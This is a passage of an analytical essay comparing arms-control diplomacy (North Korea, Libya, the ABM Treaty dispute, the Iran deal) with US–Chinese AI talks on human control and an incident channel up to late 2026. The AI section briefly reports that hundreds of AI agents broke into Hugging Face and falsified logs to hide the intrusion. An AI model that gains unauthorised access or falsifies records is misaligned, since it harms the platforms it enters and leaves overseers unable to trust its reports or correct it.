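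North Korea could see for itself that the exercise did not take place. Kim had announced his own pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests that April, and other countries could check it with seismographs and radar. He kept to the missile pause until early 2022. These unwritten promises lasted for a while because each side could see whether the other was keeping them, though Kim had also declared his testing programme complete. Nobody had a comparable way to check how much uranium North Korea was enriching.

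### The failure in Hanoi

After Singapore, American diplomats asked for a declaration of North Korea's weapons and nuclear sites. The North Koreans refused, and reportedly objected that a declaration would give the Americans a list of targets. This fear was reasonable for a weak state, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would predict it. A more limited first step, such as inspections at one plant, might have avoided the problem, but the two governments had not studied such a step together before their leaders committed themselves.

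Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted the main economic sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more dismantled, including enrichment sites elsewhere. He reportedly handed Kim a paper calling for North Korea to transfer its weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. If so, Kim received a written American definition of "denuclearization" eight months after signing a promise to work toward it. The summit ended early without an agreement.

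American officials complained that the North Korean negotiators sent to prepare the summit had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons. Better American preparation could not have given them that authority, but it could have shown Trump beforehand that the two sides were far apart. He might then have postponed the summit or asked for a smaller deal covering Yongbyon alone.

North Korea has since expanded its programme. On 18 November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told its board that North Korea had put up a new extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in about six weeks. The agency has to rely on satellite images and public information, because North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists suspected enrichment plants at Yongbyon, Kangson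 and Kusong, and quotes Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, calling the country's nuclear status "absolute". South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In November 2026 Trump was again seeking a meeting, but North Korea had not replied.

### Libya, 2003

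In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi told Britain through an existing intelligence channel that he wanted to "clear the air" about his unconventional weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) reconstructs the next nine months from memoirs and interviews with nine former officials. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met secretly with the Libyans several times. The Libyans wanted a gesture of good faith first, but President George W. Bush told Kappes to offer nothing until Libya had verifiably disarmed.

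Qadhafi objected to the word "inspections" when he met Kappes in September, but conceded that technical experts might make "visits". He still had not agreed to any visits when German and Italian authorities helped the Americans and British stop the *BBC China* in early October. The ship was carrying thousands of parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A British officer confronted the Libyans with the discovery four days later, and a joint team of specialists arrived on 19 October.

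Secrecy inside Libya hampered this first visit. Officials at the weapons sites did not know who the visitors were or who had authorised them, and some suspected that Qadhafi was testing their loyalty. The specialists left convinced that the Libyans were hiding part of the nuclear programme. Kappes presented more intelligence in November, and during a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had a nuclear weapons programme and had bought bomb designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They also disclosed about 25 tons of mustard agent. The Americans and British learned from the visits that Libya's nuclear work was more extensive than they had thought (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

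The political negotiators settled the announcement only after this. At a meeting in London on 16 December, the Libyans produced a draft that did not mention banned weapons. After six hours, they agreed to name each category and to let all the related materials leave the country. Libya's foreign minister made the statement on 19 December, after Washington and London had changed it further.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., UK Devising Plans for Libya Inspections* reported that it was unclear how the United States and Britain would share the work with the IAEA and the international chemical weapons inspectorate. But specialists had already seen dozens of sites and knew what to look for. In January 2004 an American transport aircraft took away two tons of uranium compound for enrichment, key centrifuge parts and missile guidance sets. A ship collected the bulkier equipment in March. Donald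 Mahley, who ran the removal, said that the Libyans now took his teams almost anywhere they asked to go, because the order to cooperate had come from Libya's leadership.

Very few American officials knew about the talks with Libya. Secretary of State Colin Powell learned of them only in September. Robert Joseph, who negotiated for the White House in London, believed the talks succeeded because the State and Defense departments did not know about his trip. Tobey agrees that a leak would probably have ended them. Both men took part, and their judgement can't be tested, but it seems plausible because Libya's ruler depended on looking all-powerful. The few who knew did include weapons specialists, who saw Libya's sites before the announcement. Specialists also worked on the Singapore summit. The day before it, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that more than 100 experts had been meeting for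 three months to plan how to dismantle North Korea's weapons. But they did not get to inspect North Korean sites before the leaders signed.

### Why the results differed

Libya and North Korea probably turned out differently mainly because their leaders wanted different things. Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, places Qadhafi's decision to disarm in the context of many years of diplomatic and economic isolation. Qadhafi wanted foreign investment, and his expensive nuclear programme had not produced a bomb. Kim had tested what he called a hydrogen bomb and missiles that could probably reach the United States, and he had seen rebels kill Qadhafi in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" in the spring of 2018, North Korea reacted furiously. Technical visits before the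 summit would not have made Kim want to disarm.

The Russian case supports the same conclusion. Moscow made all its promises in the same hurried way, but it withdrew the weapons it feared losing and later kept warheads its army wanted.

Because the nuclear equipment had been physically removed from Libya, Qadhafi could have restarted the programme after 2004 only by buying it again while foreign intelligence services were watching. The chemical agents stayed in Libya, where officials planned to destroy them slowly. Almost a decade later Libya had destroyed only about half, and after Qadhafi's fall the new government found several hundred mustard-filled munitions that he had never declared. Removal explains why the declared nuclear equipment stopped being a danger while the chemical stocks remained one. Neither the procedure nor Qadhafi's general wish for better relations explains this, since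 he made both promises through the same secret channel. Removal does not explain the hidden munitions, which the foreign specialists missed.

Specialists made the most difference to what the Libyan announcement covered. Without the two visits, Washington and London might have accepted a general promise in October and learned about the bomb designs much later, if at all. But the specialists arrived with evidence from the *BBC China* and from years of spying on Khan's network, and it is hard to know how much they would have found without that evidence.

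Libyan records could show which of these explanations is right. If Qadhafi had decided to give up the nuclear programme before October 2003, the visits mainly helped to establish what he had. If he decided only after the ship was stopped, the intelligence and the specialists' questions helped to persuade him. North Korean instructions for the Hanoi summit would show whether Kim was willing to close any enrichment site outside Yongbyon. If he was, better preparation might have produced a limited agreement. For the 1991 initiatives, Russian papers from the following winter would be the most useful. They might show whether Yeltsin's government would have accepted a count of its tactical warheads while it still wanted to get rid of so many.

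## Excluded legislatures and allies, and how long agreements last

Legislators who had no say in an agreement can refuse to approve it, attach demands to the next one, or support a later president who wants to leave. Allies can lobby for the same results. Such exclusion may shorten an agreement's life, but Senate approval does not guarantee that an agreement will last. President Obama never put the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor left it in less than three years. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and an American president eventually left that too.

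### Senator Jackson's amendment

When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly 2,350 missile launchers, built or under construction, and the United States about 1,700. Nixon's officials told Congress that American bombers, multiple warheads and better technology made up for the gap. An analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that supporters compared the limits with what the Soviet Union might have built in five years without an agreement, rather than with what each side had when the talks began. Senator Henry Jackson countered that "technology cannot substitute for numbers" in a permanent treaty, according to a news report in the Congressional Record (1972).

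Jackson's amendment was a non-binding request for the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it that September by 56 votes to 35. It did not change the Interim Agreement. The White House accepted it only after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, under which the United States would have threatened to abandon the agreement if the Soviet build-up went too far.

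In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), Michael Krepon argues that Jackson wanted wording few senators could oppose, so that he could later judge whether a president had satisfied it. Jackson changed his definition of equality during the debate. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted launcher numbers to take account of throw-weight, the total weight a missile can deliver. By 7 September he was including bombers. The Soviet Union had larger missiles and the United States had more bombers, so a treaty could meet one of these definitions and fail another.

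Ford pressed for equal totals in the next negotiation, at Vladivostok, largely because the Senate had asked for them in the amendment. But equal totals did not address throw-weight, and Jackson judged SALT II badly deficient. The Soviet Backfire bomber gave the treaty's opponents another argument, because the two governments disagreed about whether it was an intercontinental weapon. According to a study published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the Backfire was not one of the major issues in the talks, but it became one of the opponents' favourite issues.

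Exclusion does not explain much of Jackson's opposition. He objected to published numbers two years before he accused Kissinger of making secret deals over submarines. He was also deeply sceptical of détente and would probably have disliked any agreement the Soviet Union was willing to sign in 1972.

His campaign did not end the limits either. Both countries kept to the Interim Agreement after its five years ran out. *The Treaty Power* points out that the Senate never approved SALT II, but Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, stayed within its ceilings for five years before abandoning them. Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote the article mainly about a dispute with Reagan over the ABM Treaty, in which they were both involved.

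### The clause on future technologies

The men who negotiated the ABM Treaty knew that lasers or other devices might one day replace interceptor missiles. They dealt with this in three places:

- Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article V forbids each country to develop, test or deploy ABM systems that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
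- Agreed Statement D says that if systems based on "other physical principles" appear, the two governments will discuss limits on them and amend the treaty accordingly.

On the narrow reading, "currently" means that the list in Article II gives only the examples known in 1972. Article V therefore bans testing a laser weapon in space, and Statement D deals with lasers at fixed sites on land, which Article V does not mention. On the broad reading, the list is complete, so a laser is not an "ABM system" and Statement D applies to it but Article V does not.

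| Work on a laser defence | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing at a fixed test site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers | Banned | Allowed |
| Deployment | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Banned unless the parties agree |

Supporters of the broad reading asked why the negotiators had needed Statement D if Article II already covered lasers. Their opponents answered that without it, a country might have claimed the right to deploy lasers on land. The opponents also thought it absurd that a treaty against nationwide defences would ban interceptors in space but let a government test lasers there. Some people went further than the administration and argued that the treaty even allowed deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times'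 *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

### A record that senators had not seen

Reagan had launched SDI with a speech in March 1983. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on a Sunday television programme that the treaty did not restrict development and testing of new technologies. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan later explained the change by telling reporters that the narrow interpretation could set SDI back.

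Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the negotiating record, a mass of classified American memoranda from 1971 and 1972, showed that Moscow had never agreed to ban the testing of future systems. The Senate had not seen these papers when it approved the treaty, so senators could not tell whether he was right. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (1986) that senators needed many months to get the papers from the administration, which had wanted them to accept the new reading without seeing them. Even Sofaer did not have the full record, and in March 1987, seventeen months after McFarlane's announcement, he testified that documents were still turning up in boxes from storage.

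Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected by both parties on defence, studied the papers and concluded in findings published that spring that neither the negotiating record nor what officials had told the Senate in 1972 supported the broad reading. He conceded that Sofaer had found "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record (Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*). Sofaer admitted that his review of the 1972 hearings had been incomplete and blamed young lawyers on his staff, but he did not change his view of what the Soviets had accepted.

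Gerard Smith and other SALT I negotiators testified for the narrow reading, which Paul Nitze had also supported until October 1985. The minority staff of the Foreign Relations Committee argued for the broad reading in a study summarised in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, as did the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*. Papers published by the National Security Archive in 2001 show the American delegation working hard to limit futuristic systems. They support Nunn's account of what Washington wanted, but Sofaer's argument was about what Moscow had accepted.

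Sofaer's method could be used on almost any agreement with a secret negotiating record. Negotiators write an ambiguous clause, and officials explain one meaning to the legislature. Years later, a new administration prefers the other meaning and says the secret papers support it. Anyone who disagrees has to ask that administration for the evidence. The method works less well on the other country, which has its own notes. Marshal Akhromeyev called Sofaer's reading a "deliberate deceit" in *Pravda* within two weeks.

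A back channel would make such a claim harder to challenge at home. Smith's delegation had drafted the ABM Treaty in long formal talks, so Nunn had hundreds of pages to read and several negotiators to question. If Kissinger and Dobrynin had written the clause alone, Nunn would have had to rely on Kissinger's account of it.

Congress stopped the reinterpretation from having much practical effect. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin added a provision to a defence law in 1987 that blocked any test the narrow reading would have banned. But the dispute held up diplomacy. In January 1987 the two governments set up a working group on permitted activities, and in April Gorbachev proposed that experts draw up a list of devices to keep out of space. Such a list might have settled the question of laboratory testing that had ended the Reykjavik summit. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the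 working group had achieved nothing while Washington remained officially committed to the broad reading.

### The condition of 1988

Once Sofaer could no longer rely on the 1972 hearings, he argued that they did not matter much. The White House formally stated this position in March 1988, saying that the meaning officials had given the Senate for a clause would bind a president only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it.

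Biden and Ritch noted that this test would, oddly, have made the clauses everyone had agreed on the easiest to reinterpret. Senators mostly ask about points they dispute, so they may hardly discuss a clause if everyone agrees on what it means. Nobody can later prove that they relied on that meaning.

The INF Treaty gave the Senate a chance to respond. Nunn threatened to delay it unless senators saw its complete negotiating record (Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*), and the administration handed the record over. Biden then proposed a condition on the Senate's consent that would require the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate approved it. That shared understanding would be based on the text and on what the president's representatives had formally told the Senate about its meaning. A president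 who wanted a different interpretation would need either an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

Opponents warned that the condition could create "two treaties". If an official described a limit too strictly to the Senate, the United States would have to obey the strict version while Moscow followed a looser one. Biden and Ritch replied that nobody had found a real example, and that a president could renegotiate or withdraw if it happened. The Senate adopted the condition by 72 votes to 27 on 26 May 1988. It then voted 67 to 30 to reject an amendment that would have added Sofaer's three tests to the condition. Reagan later wrote that such a condition could not alter the Constitution's division of powers, but he had already ratified the treaty with the condition attached.

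The condition made public testimony more important than secret memoranda, so later presidents gain less from controlling the record. They can still withdraw from a treaty. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, and in 2001 George W. Bush's advisers openly said that their missile defence plans would break it. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iraq and considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War. His reasons had nothing to do with Kissinger's back channel or Sofaer's argument, and the senators who had been denied the record had spent the 1980s defending the treaty.

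### The Oman channel

The Iran deal is a more direct test, because the negotiators hid the early talks from Congress and several allies. Iran had been enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, bombs. Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States had negotiated with Iran for years without much success. In December 2011 John Kerry, then a senator, met Sultan Qaboos of Oman to open a secret channel, according to a book extract in ThePrint. American and Iranian officials first met in Oman in July 2012.

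William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, took over the secret talks in Oman in March 2013 with Jake Sullivan, Vice President Biden's national security adviser. Two members of the official American delegation, Puneet Talwar and Robert Einhorn, joined them directly from the public talks in Kazakhstan (Al-Monitor (2017)). Unlike Smith in 1971, Talwar and Einhorn knew what the American negotiators were doing in both the public and the secret talks.

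In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns defended the secrecy because he thought public talks would have been extremely difficult to start after 35 years without sustained contact. But secrecy alone did not achieve much. Burns recalled that the first Iranian envoys had authority only to explore. This changed after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 on a promise to ease the sanctions. Officials told the Associated Press that four more secret meetings between August and October produced much of an interim agreement (MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013)).

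### France, Israel and the Gulf states

Obama's officials told the other negotiating powers about the channel only that autumn. In early November ministers met in Geneva to consider a draft that drew heavily on the secret talks. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, objected publicly that it did too little about a reactor under construction at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and the meeting ended without agreement. The French had learned of the draft late but in time to change it, and the text that all the governments accepted on 24 November had stricter terms on Arak. France stayed in the final deal after the United States left.

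Israel had no seat at the talks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the interim agreement a "historic mistake", and in March 2015 he urged Congress to oppose the deal then under negotiation. Anger at the secrecy probably hardened his opposition, but his government had found out about the secret channel between Washington and Tehran in 2013, before Washington told it. Oman offered Netanyahu a channel of his own to Iran that summer. He refused because he thought it would legitimise the American talks, according to Axios' *Netanyahu rejected an Omani proposal for Israel-Iran talks in 2013* (2020). The Times of Israel reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had favoured exploring the idea, but the national security adviser, Yaakov Amidror, opposed talking to a government that wanted to destroy Israel. Netanyahu objected to Iran keeping any enrichment plants, and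 earlier briefings from Burns would not have removed those plants.

The Gulf monarchies worried less about Iran's centrifuges than about its missiles and the armed groups it supported in the region, neither of which the nuclear deal covered. Burns acknowledged their anxiety and said the deal had to be part of a wider strategy for dealing with Iran. Consulting the Gulf states might have produced a separate regional arrangement, but adding their demands to the nuclear talks could have prevented any agreement. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates welcomed it when the United States left the deal in 2018.

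### Twenty months of drafting

The secret channel produced only a starting point. Diplomats and nuclear specialists worked for another twenty months before the governments announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. It ran to more than 150 pages, with five annexes. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, settled many technical questions, and American weapons laboratories tested proposed limits.

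Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The IAEA could monitor Iran's enrichment plants continuously. It could also monitor the production of centrifuge parts for twenty years and uranium mines and mills for twenty-five. Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain, not just one plant, to build a bomb in secret.

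The negotiators also worked out what would happen if Iran refused to let inspectors into an undeclared site:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter between themselves.
2. A commission of the eight participants then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had five.
3. Iran had 3 days to comply.

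Critics complained that 24 days was long enough to hide small-scale work. This was true of some activities, such as tests of bomb components that used no nuclear material, but traces of uranium are much harder to remove.

Any participant could complain of a serious breach to the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended. If the resolution failed, the sanctions returned. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, since the United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution and bring the sanctions back.

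### Could the Senate have been persuaded?

Obama treated the deal as a set of political commitments that did not need Senate approval. Kerry, by then secretary of state, told a House committee in July 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Congress had meanwhile given itself a right to review the deal, in a law that the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1. To block the deal under that law, opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on such a resolution, two short of the 60 needed, so the deal survived with the support of 42 senators.

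A treaty would have needed 67 Senate votes, so its supporters would have had to win over 25 of the 58 opponents. Only four of the opponents were Democrats, so at least 21 Republicans would have had to change sides. In March, 47 Republicans, more than enough to defeat a treaty on their own, had signed an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

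More consultation might have won a few votes. Some senators wanted longer limits or faster access for inspectors, and Iran might have accepted small changes in return for a more secure deal. But most opponents wanted Iran to give up far more of the enrichment programme it had kept through years of sanctions, so in Putnam's terms the two win-sets did not overlap. No plausible form of consultation would have produced 67 votes for terms close to those Iran signed, and insisting on a treaty would probably have meant no deal.

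President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He complained that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored missiles and Iran's regional policy. Burns had predicted in 2016 that a president who withdrew would do so alone and that the sanctions would collapse. The allies did stay in the deal, but American sanctions still drove most large foreign companies out of Iran, so withdrawing hurt the United States less than Burns had expected.

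### Iran after the return of UN sanctions

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after Trump left the nuclear deal, then broke them in stages, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany then used the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned that September. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

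By November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the first war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and that nobody had verified what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

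Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ends for good. He also suggested that the inspections were probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). That may be an excuse, but it also illustrates the transparency–security trade-off unusually clearly. Gulf states, which had no part in the 2015 deal, have been promoting a peace plan and a regional non-aggression pact that might make nuclear concessions easier (Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal to avert renewal of US Iran*).

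### Treaties the Senate approved

Trump also left two treaties that the Senate had approved, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights (Congressional Research Service, 2023), and he did not need a vote to do so. The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to join a treaty but has no rule for leaving one.

| Agreement | Vote in the US Senate | How long it was in effect | How it ended |
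|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 | 30 years | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | 31 years | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian violation |
| New START | 71–26 | 15 years | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | No treaty vote; 42 senators blocked disapproval | Just over 2 years before the American exit | The United States left in 2018 |

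Republican presidents both signed and ended the ABM and INF treaties, so revenge by an excluded party does not explain why they ended. New START had the support of both the Senate and the Pentagon. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Washington accepted the limit of 700 delivery systems only after the military had analysed it. Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty despite this American support.

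The three approved treaties still lasted much longer than the Iran deal, but this does not prove that consultation made them last. Obama avoided a treaty vote when he already faced strong opposition, and that opposition could explain both the lack of a vote and the early exit.

If each election has a chance h of bringing in a president hostile to the agreement, and such a president has a chance p of leaving it, the agreement survives n elections with probability (1 − hp)ⁿ. If h is 50 per cent and p is 80 per cent, it has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three elections. If consultation cuts p to 20 per cent, the chance rises to 73 per cent. To show that exclusion shortens an agreement's life, researchers would have to compare how often equally hostile successors left agreements when their party had been consulted and when it had not. Reagan stayed within the SALT II ceilings for five years,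 which shows that p can be low at first even for a treaty the Senate never approved.

For the Iran deal, evidence is missing on whether Trump's party would have accepted terms in 2014 or 2015 that Tehran was also ready to give. Such terms would most likely have concerned the expiry dates. British, French and German diplomats were discussing a supplementary agreement on those dates with the State Department in early 2018, and had reportedly settled many other issues, when Trump withdrew from the deal. If notes from those talks or from Senate offices show that a somewhat longer limit would have kept even a few leading Republican senators behind the deal, and Iranian papers show that Tehran would have agreed to it, then excluding those senators probably did shorten the deal's life.

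## What US–Chinese talks on AI have produced

The American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at four meetings since 2024, but their governments have published only a few sentences about these discussions. By comparison, the Iran nuclear deal, which began with secret talks, is more than 150 pages long. The American and Chinese governments each issue their own account, so comparing the accounts gives some idea of what they agreed.

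| Meeting | In American texts | In Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No text of the military commitment | A call by Xi for AI to stay under human control |

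### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua, China's state news agency, used nearly the same words in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adding "instead of AI".

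Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had helped run the secret talks with Iran, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. In the transcript, the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter points out that China had recently refused to sign a similar pledge drawn up in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change. When a reporter suggested that officials had negotiated the sentence in advance, he said only that they had not had it at the previous year's summit and now they did.

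The sentence is clear about who must decide to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, although a leader with a few minutes to decide might depend on both. Nobody can check compliance, because inspectors would have to examine the systems each country would use to order a nuclear strike. But Sullivan saw no imminent risk that either government would let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Like George H. W. Bush in 1991, both presidents were giving up something they did not want, which is a good reason to expect the commitment to last. Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would build on it, and by May 2026 little further cooperation had followed, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

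### A dialogue with two names

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the second day neither government had published an account, so the speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* had to rely on officials' interviews and remarks. In one interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit listed 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed beef sales but contained nothing about AI. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but he did not mention a protocol.

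Officials then did some preparation. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held a first discussion of AI in September, during their regular trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington.

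The September accounts agree on the substance. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the same two items but called the technology AI rather than SI.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own term. The difference does no harm while Washington applies the new name to all AI. But "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than people, and a later administration could claim that the channel covers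 only such systems. That would create a dispute much like the one over "heavy" missiles after SALT I.

### What would count as an incident?

An incident channel is in one respect easier to check than a promise about weapons, because either government can find out whether anyone answers. It is much harder to know whether the other side is reporting everything it should. The September texts do not define an incident, name the offices that will run the channel, or list what those offices must share.

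Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, differed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The hospital attack would meet both thresholds. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. That break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

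Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government has some reason to warn a rival about an accident, if only to avoid retaliation. It is very unlikely to warn a rival about its own attack, so the channel could help with an attack only if a third party carried it out or the victim used the channel to ask questions.

Triolo said each government would also first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning may describe what an unreleased model can do or how it got past a company's defences, and a rival could exploit either. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off therefore applies to the channel, even though the channel imposes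 no limits.

A hypothetical example shows how much one government could learn about the other's honesty. Suppose ten incidents in China meet the agreed threshold in one year, and four reach American computers. If Washington traces all four to China but received a warning about only one, it knows that Beijing is withholding warnings, but it learns nothing about the six incidents that stayed inside China.

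In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release "and for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These were an American official's hopes, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later does not mention the dialogue, the exchange of testing methods or the incident channel.

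### The Shenzhen commitment

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
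- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Some invented cases show how far apart they are:

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
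| A general orders an offensive, and software chooses every target | Forbidden, unless the general's order counts as involvement | Depends on whether each strike is "major" | Allowed |
| Software starts an offensive by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour, or one who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

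It is also uncertain what Xi accepted. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is a general appeal by one leader, and it does not mention military decisions. The same account says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the absence of that word from its description of AI may be deliberate.

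There is little American confirmation either. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the commitment. Frudd (2026) says in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that the White House had not answered a request for more information. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which sounds like a plan, whereas Bessent had described something already agreed. Trump gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

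Xi probably said something close to what Bessent described. Bessent was at the meeting, and his speech on 10 November suggests that American officials had already prepared the theme of human control. Autonomous weapons were also reportedly on the agenda in May, though The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this. Even if he did, a commitment known only from one side's television interview is weaker than the Singapore statement of 2018, which Trump and Kim Jong Un signed.

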